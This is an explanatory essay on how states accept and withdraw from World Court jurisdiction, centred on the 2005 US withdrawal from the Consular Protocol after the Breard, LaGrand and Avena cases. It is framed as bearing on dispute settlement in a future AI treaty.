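# Optional protocols and binding dispute settlement: the US withdrawal from World Court jurisdiction and its lessons for an international AI agreement

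## How states consent to the World Court and how they withdraw consent

In March 2005 the United States withdrew from a short treaty that let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decide disputes about the treatment of consuls and of foreigners under arrest. It had just lost two cases before the court. Some people conclude from this that a state that loses in court will withdraw, so clauses that send treaty disputes to a court cannot secure compliance, and a future treaty on advanced AI should not rely on them.

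Whether that follows depends on what a state gives up when it withdraws consent, which depends on how it consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), also known as the World Court, sits in The Hague and is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges, whom the General Assembly and the Security Council elect for nine-year terms, decide legal disputes between states. Every UN member has access to the Court, but the Court can decide a case against a state only if that state has also accepted its jurisdiction. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), a guide for foreign ministries prepared by seven states, sets out both conditions. A national court, by contrast, can hear a claim against a defendant who never agreed to its jurisdiction.

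### Three ways to consent in advance

Two states can agree to send a dispute to the Court after it has broken out, but a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree. The consent that matters for compliance is given early, before anyone knows who will sue whom. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, count 150 contentious cases up to December 2019. States submitted 18 of them jointly. In 111, one state sued alone, relying on consent the other had given earlier.

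Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to accept it. A state that has accepted it cannot then pick which cases to face.

A state can consent by joining a treaty with a compromissory clause, an article that sends disputes about the treaty to a court or tribunal. It accepts the clause when it joins, unless it enters a valid reservation, meaning a statement on joining that excludes the article. A clause in an aviation treaty, for example, gives the Court power only over disputes about that treaty.

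The broadest way for a state to consent is to make an optional-clause declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. Vermeer and Akande describe the system as a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted the Court to have jurisdiction over all states, and the great powers, which did not. Under this reciprocal system, a state that has made a declaration can sue, and be sued by, only other states that have made one. Most declarations also contain exceptions that either party to a dispute can invoke. The United States made a declaration in 1946 and ended it in 1986.

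Applicants invoked at least one compromissory clause in 59 of the 111 cases and the optional clause in 53. In 30 cases, they relied on a general dispute-settlement treaty such as the Pact of Bogotá, under which Latin American states accept the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes among themselves. The figures overlap because many applicants cite more than one basis for jurisdiction.

An optional protocol covers a single treaty, as a compromissory clause does, but it is a separate treaty, and joining it is optional, as making a declaration is. The United States left the United Nations' *Optional Protocol concerning the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes* (1963), or Consular Protocol, which accompanies the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963 (the Consular Convention). The convention governs the work of consuls and, in Article 36, requires the authorities to tell arrested foreigners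 without delay that they may contact their consulate.

Article I of the Protocol says that disputes about the interpretation or application of the Consular Convention "shall lie within the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice", and any party to the dispute that has joined the Protocol may bring them there by its own application. Under two further articles, once one side has told the other that a dispute exists, they have two months in which they may agree on arbitration or conciliation instead. A conciliation commission then has five months to make recommendations. If the parties have not accepted those within another two months, either can go to the Court. The Protocol has ten articles, none of which deals with withdrawal. A law professor's blog post, *US Announces Withdrawal From Consular Convention* (2005), reprints them in full.

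A state that joins the Optional Protocol can sue any other party over any breach of the Consular Convention. In return, as Quigley (2009) explains in *The United States' Withdrawal from International Court of Justice Jurisdiction*, every other party can do the same to it. The Protocol took effect for the United States on 24 December 1969, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol concerning the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes*. Iran joined in 1975, and in 1979 the United States relied on the Protocol, among other treaties, to sue Iran over the seizure of US embassy staff. Mexico joined in March 2002 and sued the United States the following year.

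### Why the drafters put jurisdiction in a separate treaty

The separate protocol was a fallback, and the United States accepted it with regret.

Switzerland had proposed an optional protocol in 1958, at the first UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, because delegates would not accept anything stronger. Delegates to the 1961 conference on diplomatic relations used the same device. A United Nations index of that conference lists debates on a disputes article on 30 March and 4 April 1961. By 14 April, the closing day, delegates were dealing with an optional protocol. The resulting treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol concerning the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes* (1961), or Diplomatic Protocol, opens in almost the same words as the consular protocol adopted two years later.

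Ninety-five states sent delegates to Vienna in March 1963 to write the consular treaty, according to the United Nations' *Codification Division Publications*. The draft they started from had nothing on disputes. The United States proposed an article under which any dispute "shall be submitted at the request of either of the parties" to the ICJ, unless they agreed on another method. Its delegate argued that codifying the law and securing compliance with it should go together, and that the response to the proposal would show how far other governments really supported international law. Quigley traces the motive to the Soviet Union, where the authorities had sometimes arrested Americans without notifying US consuls, so the United States seems to have expected to be the one bringing cases.

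The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1963) records close votes on the American proposal. An Argentine amendment that would have required both sides' consent to each case failed by 25 to 22, and the American text passed by 31 to 28, with 13 abstentions. Delegates then voted 27 to 24 to add an escape clause, originally proposed by Switzerland and reintroduced by Yugoslavia, that let a state declare itself outside the Court's jurisdiction. The American text and the escape clause became draft Article 72, which the committee adopted by 39 to 14, with 15 abstentions.

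The article needed a two-thirds majority in the full conference. In committee, the whole article had won more than two-thirds of the votes cast, but the paragraph on compulsory jurisdiction had won barely half when voted on separately. Cameron, the American delegate, told the plenary on 22 April that recent consultations had confirmed the article would fall short. India and nineteen other delegations had prepared a replacement that would move the Court's jurisdiction from the Convention to an optional protocol.

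The record of that day's debate, the United Nations' *21st meeting of the Plenary* (1963), is the best evidence of why so many governments objected. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, argued that international law still had too many gaps for a court to decide every dispute, and that there was no effective way to enforce the Court's judgments. He thought perhaps the most important reason was that some states did not trust the Court to be impartial. The American continent had five judges, while Asia had two and Africa one. Argentina wanted to consent case by case. Romania argued that sovereignty was paramount for countries that had won it through hard struggle, and that the Court was the most difficult and costly way to settle a dispute.

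Supporters of Article 72 replied with a good argument for making the Court's jurisdiction the default. Sweden's delegate pointed out that under the article, a state that wanted to avoid the Court would have to say so openly. Under a protocol, it could do so by not signing. Switzerland added that several states might do just that, as they had since 1958. Yugoslavia preferred the protocol because it invited states to affirm their faith in international justice rather than announce a departure from it. But its delegate also remarked that Yugoslavia was the only country in Europe or America to have ratified the Diplomatic Protocol so far, which supported Switzerland's argument that states might stay out of a separate document.

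Cameron had hoped that states unwilling to accept the Court's jurisdiction in general would accept it for a technical treaty of modest political importance. He said that adopting a protocol would amount to admitting that nothing had improved since 1958, but he would accept the protocol if Article 72 could not pass. The conference adopted the protocol by 79 votes to none, with 3 abstentions, and so never voted on Article 72.

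The margin is weak evidence of support for compulsory jurisdiction, because a government that never intended to appear in The Hague could vote for the protocol without binding itself. Czechoslovakia and Romania, both firmly against compulsory jurisdiction, spoke in favour of the protocol. The arrangement helped the Consular Convention gain members, since states that refused the Court's jurisdiction could join without having to enter reservations. Quigley takes this to be the purpose of the technique. The arrangement also gave later opponents of compulsory jurisdiction a precedent. According to United Nations records, a delegate at the General Assembly's twenty-fourth session opposed a Swiss proposal for an ICJ clause in the convention on special missions, observing that neither Vienna convention contained one.

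The conference argued at length about how states would accept the Court's jurisdiction, but Quigley found no proposal for a withdrawal clause and no delegate who mentioned withdrawal.

### The duty to comply with a judgment

An ICJ judgment is final, and neither side can appeal. Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, each UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party.

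A UN member's duty to comply with the Court's decisions comes from Article 94 of the UN Charter, not from the treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, so leaving the Consular Protocol does not end it. In January 1972 West Germany was not yet a UN member, and the Charter did not oblige it to comply. It therefore attached a declaration to the Protocol, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, in which it undertook to comply in good faith with the Court's decisions and to accept a member's obligations under Article 94.

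If a state fails to carry out a judgment, Article 94(2) lets the winning state turn to the Security Council. The Council may make recommendations or decide on measures, but it has no obligation to act. Any of its five permanent members can also veto a resolution, including one directed at itself. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for compliance with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it. Krishna Rao's 1963 complaint about missing machinery is still a fair description of the system.

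Two weaknesses are easy to confuse when drawing lessons from the US withdrawal in 2005. The Court cannot force a powerful state to obey, and a state can leave some of the treaties that give the Court jurisdiction. The first weakness would remain even if states could not leave. A permanent member of the Security Council could block enforcement of every judgment against it even if it never left the Consular Protocol.

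Any pressure to comply with a judgment must therefore come mostly from outside the Council. Seven governments wrote the 2014 handbook to persuade others to accept the Court, so its claim that states usually make every effort to comply is weak evidence by itself.

### Leaving, and what stays behind

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for leaving treaties. The United States has never joined it but regards most of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed anything. Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Many treaties contain an exit clause, usually with a period of notice. Quigley attributes this to governments being more willing to ratify a treaty when they know they can leave if it proves a bad bargain.

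Article 56 covers treaties that, like the Consular Protocol, have no provision on withdrawal. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless there is evidence that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, whom Quigley quotes, puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to leave.

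The exception for treaties whose nature implies a right to withdraw is hard to define. Writers usually include alliances, commercial treaties and the founding treaties of international organisations. Alliances and commercial treaties presuppose that the parties are on good terms, and an organisation may change in ways that a member dislikes. In 1997 the ICJ declined to apply the exception to a treaty between Hungary and Slovakia for joint works on the Danube, because the treaty had set up a lasting scheme of joint investment and operation. Aust would also let states leave treaties on dispute settlement, arguing that a court's jurisdiction rests on consent. Quigley replies that every treaty rests on consent, so this reasoning would let states out of all of them and make Article 56 pointless. Quigley's reply to that argument seems right, but the question remains unsettled because states have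 so rarely tested it.

If a government says it has withdrawn its consent and another state sues it anyway, the ICJ, not the government, decides whether the withdrawal was valid. Article 36(6) of the ICJ's Statute gives it the power to settle disputes over its own jurisdiction.

On 6 April 1984, the United States notified the Court that its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction would not apply, for two years, to disputes connected with events in Central America. Nicaragua sued three days later. The declaration had promised six months' notice before termination, and in November 1984 the Court held the United States to that promise and ruled that it could hear the case. Other states can therefore still file cases during a notice period.

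Withdrawing consent does not end a case that has already been filed. In the leading case, *Nottebohm*, Liechtenstein sued Guatemala in December 1951, and Guatemala's declaration expired in January 1952. The Court ruled in 1953 that the expiry did not affect a case already before it. Similarly, the United States ended its declaration with effect from April 1986, but the Court still gave its final judgment for Nicaragua that June.

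Suppose, for example, that states A and B both belong to the Consular Convention and the Consular Protocol, and that neither has made an optional-clause declaration. Suppose also that the law allows withdrawal from the Protocol on twelve months' notice. If A gives notice on 1 March 2030, its withdrawal takes effect on 1 March 2031.

| What happens | Does the duty still hold? | Can the Court decide? |
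|---|---|---|
| The Court ruled against A in 2029, and A has not yet complied | Yes, under Article 94 of the Charter | It already has |
| B sues on 1 February 2031, and the hearing is in 2032 | Yes | Yes, because A was still a party when B filed |
| A's police fail to tell B's citizen of his rights in January 2031, and B sues that June | Yes | No |
| A's police do the same thing in 2033 | Yes | No |
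| B's police do it to A's citizen in 2033 | Yes | No, because A has lost its own right to sue |

The third row shows the main benefit of withdrawing, which is that a state can put even an old breach out of the Court's reach if the injured state was slow to file. Withdrawal does not make the breach lawful. The middle column is the same in every row because the underlying obligation is in the Consular Convention, and the state has withdrawn only its consent to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about it. The State Department made the same distinction in March 2005, when its spokesman said that the United States remained committed to the Convention and would comply with the recent judgment against it, but would take later disputes somewhere other than the ICJ.

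By contrast, a party bound by a compromissory clause can withdraw from it only by leaving the whole treaty, unless it made a reservation on joining. If the American proposal of 1963 had been adopted in its original form, the United States could have escaped the Court's jurisdiction in 2005 only by leaving the Consular Convention, and its consuls would have lost their treaty right to reach Americans in foreign jails. It might not have been able to leave at all, because the Convention has no withdrawal clause either, and *US Announces Withdrawal From Consular Convention* says it is very hard to argue seriously that such a basic treaty implies a right to leave.

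Once the court no longer has jurisdiction, an injured state still has the older methods of protest, negotiation and retaliation in kind. One paragraph of the 1963 draft Convention permitted a form of retaliation by allowing a state to apply the Convention restrictively towards another that had done the same to it. Hungary and Poland wanted a separate vote on the paragraph in the hope of striking it out. In the United Nations' *20th meeting of the Plenary* (1963), two days before the conference adopted the protocol, Sweden's delegate said he would have given the paragraph up if the Convention had contained an adequate and objective way of settling disputes. Since it did not, he said, states had to keep retaliation available as a last resort.

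## The consular cases and the 2005 withdrawal

The United States used the Consular Protocol once to bring a case to the ICJ as the injured state, against Iran. Paraguay, Germany and Mexico later used the same Protocol to sue the United States over their citizens on American death rows. Paraguay dropped its case after Virginia executed the Paraguayan prisoner, and the United States lost the other two.

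### The hostages in Tehran

Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States filed its case later that month. Part of the claim, based on the Consular Convention, was that Iran was stopping US consuls from working and so depriving other Americans in Iran of their help. In a written argument the following January, American lawyers told the Court that the Convention gives rights to foreigners who need a consul, though by the late 1990s the US government was arguing the opposite.

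Quigley recounts that Iran asked the Court not to take up the complaint unless it also examined "more than 25 years of continual interference" by the United States in Iranian affairs. The Court went ahead, and in May 1980 it ruled unanimously that Iran must release the hostages. Iran held them until January 1981 and released them under an agreement that Algeria had brokered, so the judgment alone did not free them. Quigley still thinks the ruling was valuable because it helped the United States win over opinion abroad when Iran was justifying the seizure by pointing to past American interference.

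### Article 36 and the bar on late claims

Under Article 36 of the Consular Convention, police who arrest a foreigner must tell him without delay that he can have his consulate notified. If he asks them to, they must do so without delay. Consular officers may then visit him, write to him and arrange for a lawyer. In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals* (2004), a case before the International Court of Justice, Mexico stressed how much this help can matter when a defendant faces a death sentence. For example, a consulate can help defence lawyers investigate his family background and mental condition.

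Under the article's second paragraph, each country's own law governs how people exercise these rights, provided the law gives "full effect" to the purposes behind them.

For a long time, American authorities often ignored the rules on consular notification. In *President Bush's Determination Regarding Mexican Nationals and Consular Convention Rights*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, the law professor Frederic Kirgis writes that few police officers, and apparently few court-appointed defence lawyers, had heard of them. He adds that in scores of homicide cases, courts sentenced foreigners to death although nobody had told them in time that they could contact their consulates.

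The federal government had accepted the duties in Article 36, but state and local police make most arrests in the United States, and state courts pass most death sentences. Those courts, and the federal courts that review their decisions, applied the rule of "procedural default", under which a defendant generally cannot raise a legal point later if he could have raised it at trial but did not. The rule makes sense for points that a competent lawyer ought to spot, but it works badly for a right that the police are supposed to tell people about. Foreign defendants who had never heard of Article 36 did not mention it at trial, so later courts refused to consider it.

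The US government also maintained that Article 36 created duties only between governments, so an apology to the prisoner's government was a sufficient remedy. It relied on a line in the Convention's preamble that the purpose of "such privileges and immunities" is not to benefit individuals. Quigley found in the records of the 1963 conference that the delegates meant the privileges of consuls, such as their tax exemptions. Former colonies were suspicious of these privileges and wanted to make clear that consuls did not hold them for their own benefit. The American delegation had explained the line to the US Senate in the same way, which makes the government's later reading hard to defend. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected that reading in 1999 and pointed out that the United States had argued the opposite against Iran.

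### Breard

Virginia convicted Angel Francisco Breard, a Paraguayan, of attempted rape and capital murder in 1993 and sentenced him to death. Nobody had told him he could contact his consulate. His lawyers first raised Article 36 in federal court, after his state appeals had run out, and two federal courts rejected the claim as too late. These facts come from *Avena & Other Mexican Nationals (Mex. v. U.S.)*, a 2005 case note in a Tulane University law journal.

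Paraguay sued at the ICJ on 3 April 1998, eleven days before Breard's execution date, and asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. On 9 April the Court unanimously indicated that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until it decided the case.

The US Supreme Court refused to step in. It reasoned that a country's own procedural rules govern how people invoke a treaty there, unless the treaty clearly provides otherwise. It added that a 1996 law restricted late claims, and that in American law a newer statute overrides an older treaty. According to ASIL, the Court also thought it "extremely doubtful" that a breach of the Convention should overturn a conviction unless the breach had affected the trial.

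Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked Virginia's governor to postpone the execution. She told him that the United States needed other countries to let its consuls reach arrested Americans, but she did not claim that Virginia had a legal duty to wait. The governor refused, and Virginia executed Breard on 14 April. In November the United States apologised to Paraguay, and the case ended that month without a judgment, so the Court did not decide whether Article 36 protects individuals or whether states must obey provisional measures.

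### LaGrand

Both questions arose again within a year. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German citizens who had lived in the United States since childhood. In 1982 they took part in an attempted bank robbery in Arizona in which the bank manager died and another employee was seriously injured. An Arizona court sentenced both to death in 1984. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (2001), the German consulate learned of their case only in 1992, from the brothers themselves, who had found out about their rights from other sources. By then the procedural default rule prevented them from relying on the Convention.

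Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany filed its case on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. The Court ordered provisional measures on 3 March, in almost the same words it had used for Breard. The US Supreme Court denied Germany's request to enforce them, and Arizona executed Walter the same day.

Germany carried on with the case although both men were dead, and International Court of Justice records show that it asked for no money.

 

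Germany asked the Court to find that the United States had broken Article 36 by not informing the brothers of their rights, and again by applying the procedural default rule to them. It also asked the Court to find that the United States had disobeyed the order of 3 March, and it sought an assurance that the United States would not repeat such acts.

The United States admitted that it had not informed the brothers, but said that it had apologised and was taking substantial steps to prevent a repetition. It asked the International Court of Justice to dismiss Germany's other claims, arguing that Germany was trying to turn the Court into the "ultimate court of appeal in national criminal proceedings". The Court replied that Germany was only asking it to apply international law to the dispute, even if that meant looking at what American courts had done.

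In its judgment of 27 June 2001, the Court ruled by fourteen votes to one that the United States had breached its obligations to Germany and to the brothers. *International Court of Justice Rules in Favor of Germany* (2001), a case note in the German Law Journal, counts this among the judgment's "watershed rulings". If Article 36 protects the prisoner as well as Germany, an apology to Germany might not settle the matter, because the prisoner also needs some way to invoke the article.

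The Court objected to how the procedural default rule was applied, not to the rule itself. When a defendant had missed his chance at trial because the authorities had not told him of his rights, using the rule against him kept Article 36 from having its "full effect".

The ruling on provisional measures reached well beyond consular law. The International Court of Justice found for the first time that such orders are legally binding, according to its *Press Release ICJ/601*. The English text of Article 41 of its Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text has the stronger "doivent être prises" (must be taken). The Court resolved the difference by looking to the purpose of the Statute, which is to enable it to settle disputes by binding decisions. It cannot do that if one side may destroy the subject of the dispute before the judges rule.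 By thirteen votes to two, the Court held that the United States had failed to take all the measures at its disposal to keep Walter LaGrand alive.

No remedy could help the brothers, so the Court set one for future cases. If an American court again imposed a severe penalty on a German who had not been informed of his rights, an apology would not be enough. The United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence in light of the breach, though it could do so "by means of its own choosing". The Court accepted the American programme for training and informing the police as sufficient to meet Germany's request for an assurance.

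The United States stayed in the Protocol for more than three and a half years after this defeat, which does not fit a simple rule that a state withdraws once it loses. However, the defeat had imposed little burden on the United States, because both prisoners were already dead and the judgment let it choose how to review future cases.

### Avena

Mexico's case was much larger and concerned people who were still alive. Mexico sued on 9 January 2003 on behalf of 54 Mexicans on death row. In the 52 cases that remained by the end, courts in California had passed 28 of the death sentences, courts in Texas 15, and courts in seven other states the rest. Mexico said that in 29 of these cases its consulates had learned of the arrest only after the death sentence.

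In February 2003 the Court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of César Fierro, Roberto Moreno and Osvaldo Torres, who had run out of appeals. All three were still alive when the Court gave judgment on 31 March 2004, although an Oklahoma court had by then set a date for Torres's execution.

The United States raised four objections to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and five to the admissibility of Mexico's claims. Several amounted to a complaint that Mexico wanted the Court to judge the American criminal justice system. The Court unanimously rejected all nine. It answered the complaint by saying that the Protocol gave it power to determine what the Convention requires. If the Convention placed duties on a country's courts, the Court had to be able to examine what those courts had done.

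The two governments also disagreed about the words "without delay". Mexico read them as "immediately", and in any case before questioning. The United States thought 24 to 72 hours was normal for notifying a consulate. The Court found that no delegate in 1963 had proposed "immediately" or mentioned interrogation, and it rejected Mexico's reading. It held that the police must inform a prisoner once they realise he is a foreigner, or have grounds to think he probably is. The judges suggested that officers could do so while reading suspects their rights to silence and a lawyer, as some American police forces already did.

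Accounts of the case give different numbers of prisoners because the judgment contains several counts.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 54 | Mexicans named in the original application |
| 52 | Cases left after Mexico withdrew two. One man was also a US citizen, and police had told the other of his rights before questioning him |
| 51 | Prisoners whom the authorities failed to inform without delay. The Court left out Ramón Salcido, who had said on arrest that he was a US citizen |
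| 49 | Prisoners whose consulate the authorities failed to notify. The Court left out one man who had declined notification and one whose consulate heard within three working days |
| 34 | Prisoners for whom Mexico lost the chance to arrange a lawyer in time |
| 3 | Prisoners with no appeals left, whom the United States had already denied review and reconsideration |

Mexico also tried to add two more prisoners in October 2003. The United States objected, and the Court refused the request so that the two governments would remain on an equal procedural footing. The "Fifty-Two" in the Tulane note's title is the number of cases before the Court. The United States violated the right to information of 51 prisoners, and the International Court of Justice used that number in its press release, which refers to "Mr. Avena and 50 other Mexican nationals".

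Mexico mainly wanted the United States to annul all the convictions and sentences. The Court refused because the United States had broken international law by failing to inform the prisoners and their consulates, not by convicting the prisoners. It also refused to order American courts to exclude confessions that prisoners had made before learning of their rights, and left those courts to decide the question case by case. It declined to decide whether consular notification is a human right, and it found no proof of a general pattern of violations.

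Mexico did win on who must carry out the review. The United States argued that state governors and pardon boards could do it through clemency, the power to pardon a prisoner or reduce his sentence. This was a serious argument, because LaGrand had left the choice of means to the United States, and clemency officials are not bound by the procedural default rule, so they can consider a breach of the Convention that a court would refuse to hear. Mexico answered that clemency was "standardless, secretive, and immune from judicial oversight". It added that the board at the LaGrands' clemency hearing had taken the breach into account, and that the Court had still ruled against the United States.

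The International Court of Justice sided with Mexico. It held that the review must cover the conviction as well as the sentence, and must give full weight to the breach, "whatever may be the actual outcome". It considered courts the right place for this review and found that clemency, as American states then practised it, was not sufficient on its own. It added that the same reasoning applies to foreigners who are not Mexican.

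Fourteen of the fifteen judges supported the order for review and reconsideration. They included the American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility towards the United States. The order was fairly modest, since an American court could examine a case, decide that the breach had made no difference, and leave the death sentence in place. But it required state courts to reopen cases that their own rules treated as closed, and the federal government had no routine way to make them comply.

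### A promise to comply and a letter of withdrawal

José Medellín, one of the 51 prisoners, was on death row in Texas. He asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the Avena judgment, and the Court scheduled a hearing for 28 March 2005.

In a memorandum to his attorney general on 28 February, President George W. Bush determined that the United States would "discharge its international obligations" under Avena by having state courts give effect to the judgment in the cases of the 51 Mexicans. The courts were to do so "in accordance with general principles of comity", the respect that courts show to one another's decisions. Government lawyers attached the memorandum to a brief supporting Texas against Medellín.

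Kirgis, writing for ASIL, saw Bush's memorandum as a statement of respect for international law, because the United States had been reluctant in some earlier cases to concede that it had to obey the Court. He was less sure what Bush meant by "comity", which implies goodwill more than legal duty. Texas disputed that a president could instruct its courts in this way.

A week later, on 7 March, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice notified the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, that the United States "hereby withdraws" from the Protocol and would no longer recognise the jurisdiction it conferred. Her three-sentence letter (Rice 2005) gave no reasons, cited no legal basis and set no period of notice.

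The State Department explained the withdrawal over the next few days. Spokeswoman Darla Jordan told reporters the Court had interpreted the Convention in ways the United States had not anticipated when it joined, and was in effect supervising the American criminal justice system. Another spokesman, Adam Ereli, called it an "unexpected and unwelcome precedent" that people who disliked state court decisions could use an international court as a court of appeal. He said the United States disagreed with the Avena judgment but would still carry it out, because it had freely accepted the Court's jurisdiction at the time.

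Both spokespeople also pointed out that about 70 per cent of the countries in the Convention had never joined the Protocol. One of them, Jordan, gave Brazil, Canada, Russia, Spain and the country of Jordan as examples (Liptak, 2005, *US Says It Has Withdrawn From World Judicial Body*, New York Times). Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia had joined it.

The figure was accurate, and it shows that the United States had not abandoned a universal commitment. It does less to justify the withdrawal itself, because the United States, unlike countries that never joined, had made a promise to the other parties. It had also proposed compulsory jurisdiction in 1963 and used it against Iran. Quigley searched for other withdrawals from optional protocols of this kind and found none before 2005.

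The claim that nobody had foreseen such cases is partly right. In 1963 the American delegates were thinking of Americans in Soviet jails, and nothing in the Convention mentions reopening a conviction. But they wanted the Court to be able to judge how another country's police treated arrested foreigners, and they must have known that other countries could use the same power against the United States. By 2005 the government had also had warning from Breard and LaGrand. The real change was probably that the United States now expected to be defending such cases rather than bringing them.

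Ereli exaggerated when he described an international court that "can reverse the decisions of our national courts," because the ICJ had expressly refused to annul any conviction. His complaint was stronger as an objection to the remedy. Treaties rarely specify what a state must do after a breach, so the duty to make reparation comes from general international law. A government may reasonably feel that it never agreed to the form of reparation a court later chooses.

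Peter Spiro, a law professor, told Liptak that the withdrawal was "a sore-loser kind of move". Harold Koh, the dean of Yale Law School and a former State Department official, called it counterproductive. He saw the memorandum and the letter as parts of one strategy, in which the first step was "to take the bat out of the Supreme Court's hand". On his reading, the government would deal with the 51 prisoners on its own terms, which would give the justices less reason to rule on Medellín's claim, and then prevent similar cases. The timing fits Koh's and Ereli's explanations equally well, since a government that meant to honour one judgment and avoid the next would also act in that order.

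Quigley adds that the United States gave up its own right to sue. Attacks on consulates are fairly common, and smaller disputes arise too. When he wrote, in 2009, American diplomats were refusing to pay London's congestion charge, which they regarded as a tax that the Convention exempted them from. Without the Protocol, the United States probably had no way to take that dispute to the ICJ. He also stresses that the American reading of Article 36 had become isolated. No government defended the United States in Medellín's case. The European Union filed a brief in favour of a judicial remedy, supported by its 25 members and 21 other European states, and thirteen Latin American states filed another.

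In a 2007 study that Quigley discusses, Michael Reisman and Mahnoush Arsanjani argued that the United States was by then making an honest effort to inform arrested foreigners of their rights under Article 36, so further lawsuits could do little to improve compliance. They thought such lawsuits would probably be covert attempts to abolish the death penalty, and that a stream of them could cause a federal government serious and perhaps insoluble trouble with its states.

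Quigley replies that the effort they describe concerned only the duty to inform. The government still denied that a prisoner had any right to a remedy when the police failed in that duty, the point it had lost in The Hague. His reply is convincing on whether the United States was complying, but it does less to answer their explanation of why the United States left. Opposition to capital punishment clearly drove much of the foreign interest in these cases, and a government can be mistaken about the law and still have a real problem with its states.

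The withdrawal was also narrow, covering only the treaty under which the United States expected more death-penalty cases. Lori Damrosch, a law professor at Columbia, told Liptak that the country continued to accept the Court's jurisdiction under about 70 other treaties, on subjects such as navigation, terrorism, narcotics and copyright. If losing Avena had turned the government against international courts in general, it could have tried to leave those as well.

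### Whether the withdrawal was valid

The Protocol has no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the United States therefore had to show either that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw.

The 1963 records do not show what the parties intended. Quigley notes that the American delegate called the disputes article one of the most important points connected with the Convention, and suggests that states that thought compulsory jurisdiction so central would not have wanted one another to be free to repudiate it. This is not a strong argument, because the delegate was defending an article that would have covered every party, and the conference preferred a protocol. That preference does not help the United States much either, since being free to join a treaty does not necessarily mean being free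 to leave it.

The case for an implied right therefore rests on the nature of the treaty. Kirgis expected the United States to argue that any optional protocol of this type permits withdrawal. Aust, who accepted a right to withdraw, relied on practice as well as the argument from consent, claiming that states had left such protocols before without legal objection. Quigley found that the only example Aust cited was the US withdrawal of 2005, which cannot be evidence of earlier practice.

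The reactions in 2005 give the United States only slight support. Annan, as the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty and its records), circulated Rice's letter to the other parties and posted it on the UN's treaty website as a "communication". He had been less neutral in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the UN Secretariat replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every party agreed. Britain also objected when Senegal withdrew from two treaties on the law of the sea. Quigley reports no such objection to the American letter, but he warns against reading much into the silence, because there is no set procedure for responding to a withdrawal, and a state that considers one invalid can wait until it has a reason to sue.

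Only a lawsuit could have settled the matter. Quigley thought the United States would have faced "an uphill argument". He was probably right on the law as it stood, but there was so little practice to go on that the judges could reasonably have decided either way.

Rice's failure to give the twelve months' notice required by Article 56 was a clearer defect. In the ASIL commentary, Kirgis doubted that customary law holds a country outside that convention to such an exact period. Custom does require reasonable notice, however, and the Court had held the United States to that principle in Nicaragua's case in 1984. Kirgis put a reasonable period at around twelve months. On that view, even if the United States had a right to leave, other parties could have sued it under the Protocol until about March 2006.

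The Senate had consented to the Protocol in 1969, but the executive withdrew by letter without asking for another vote. Kirgis notes that one could argue that American law requires the Senate's consent to withdraw, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. It came closest in 1979, when members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. The justices had the case dismissed on procedural grounds, and Carter's decision stood.

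## Whether the United States complied before and after it left

The United States had a poor record of obeying the ICJ both before and after it left the Consular Protocol in March 2005, which suggests that leaving did not cause the disobedience. The legal obstacle that blocked the Avena judgment in Texas was also much older than the withdrawal.

### Compliance while the Protocol was in force

Virginia executed Angel Breard five days after the ICJ's order of April 1998, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand on the day of the order in his case, in March 1999. The ICJ did not rule until 2001 that such orders are binding, which gave the United States an excuse. The executions are therefore weaker evidence of defiance, but still good evidence that accepting the Court's jurisdiction was not enough to stop an execution.

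The federal government did not try very hard to stop Virginia from executing Breard. While Secretary of State Albright was asking Virginia's governor to wait, the Justice Department was arguing in the US Supreme Court against a stay, according to *What to Know Foreign Nationals and the Death Penalty*, a briefing from the Death Penalty Information Center, an American research group.

Lower courts also rejected such prisoners' claims on grounds other than lateness. Quigley found that some accepted the government's view that Article 36 gave individuals no rights. Others held that it gave them a right but no remedy, or asked for proof that the breach had harmed the defence and found none. Congress passed no law to carry out the LaGrand judgment in the almost four years between the US defeat in that case and the withdrawal.

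Osbaldo Torres, one of the Mexicans in the Avena case, did get a review. On 13 May 2004, six weeks after the judgment, Oklahoma's highest criminal court halted his execution and ordered a hearing on his consular claim and the quality of his lawyers' work. The same day, the governor reduced his sentence to life without parole. The trial court later found that the breach of his consular rights had harmed his defence, and the higher court upheld that finding in September 2005 (Death Penalty Information Center, *Case Outcomes of Foreign Nationals*, 2025).

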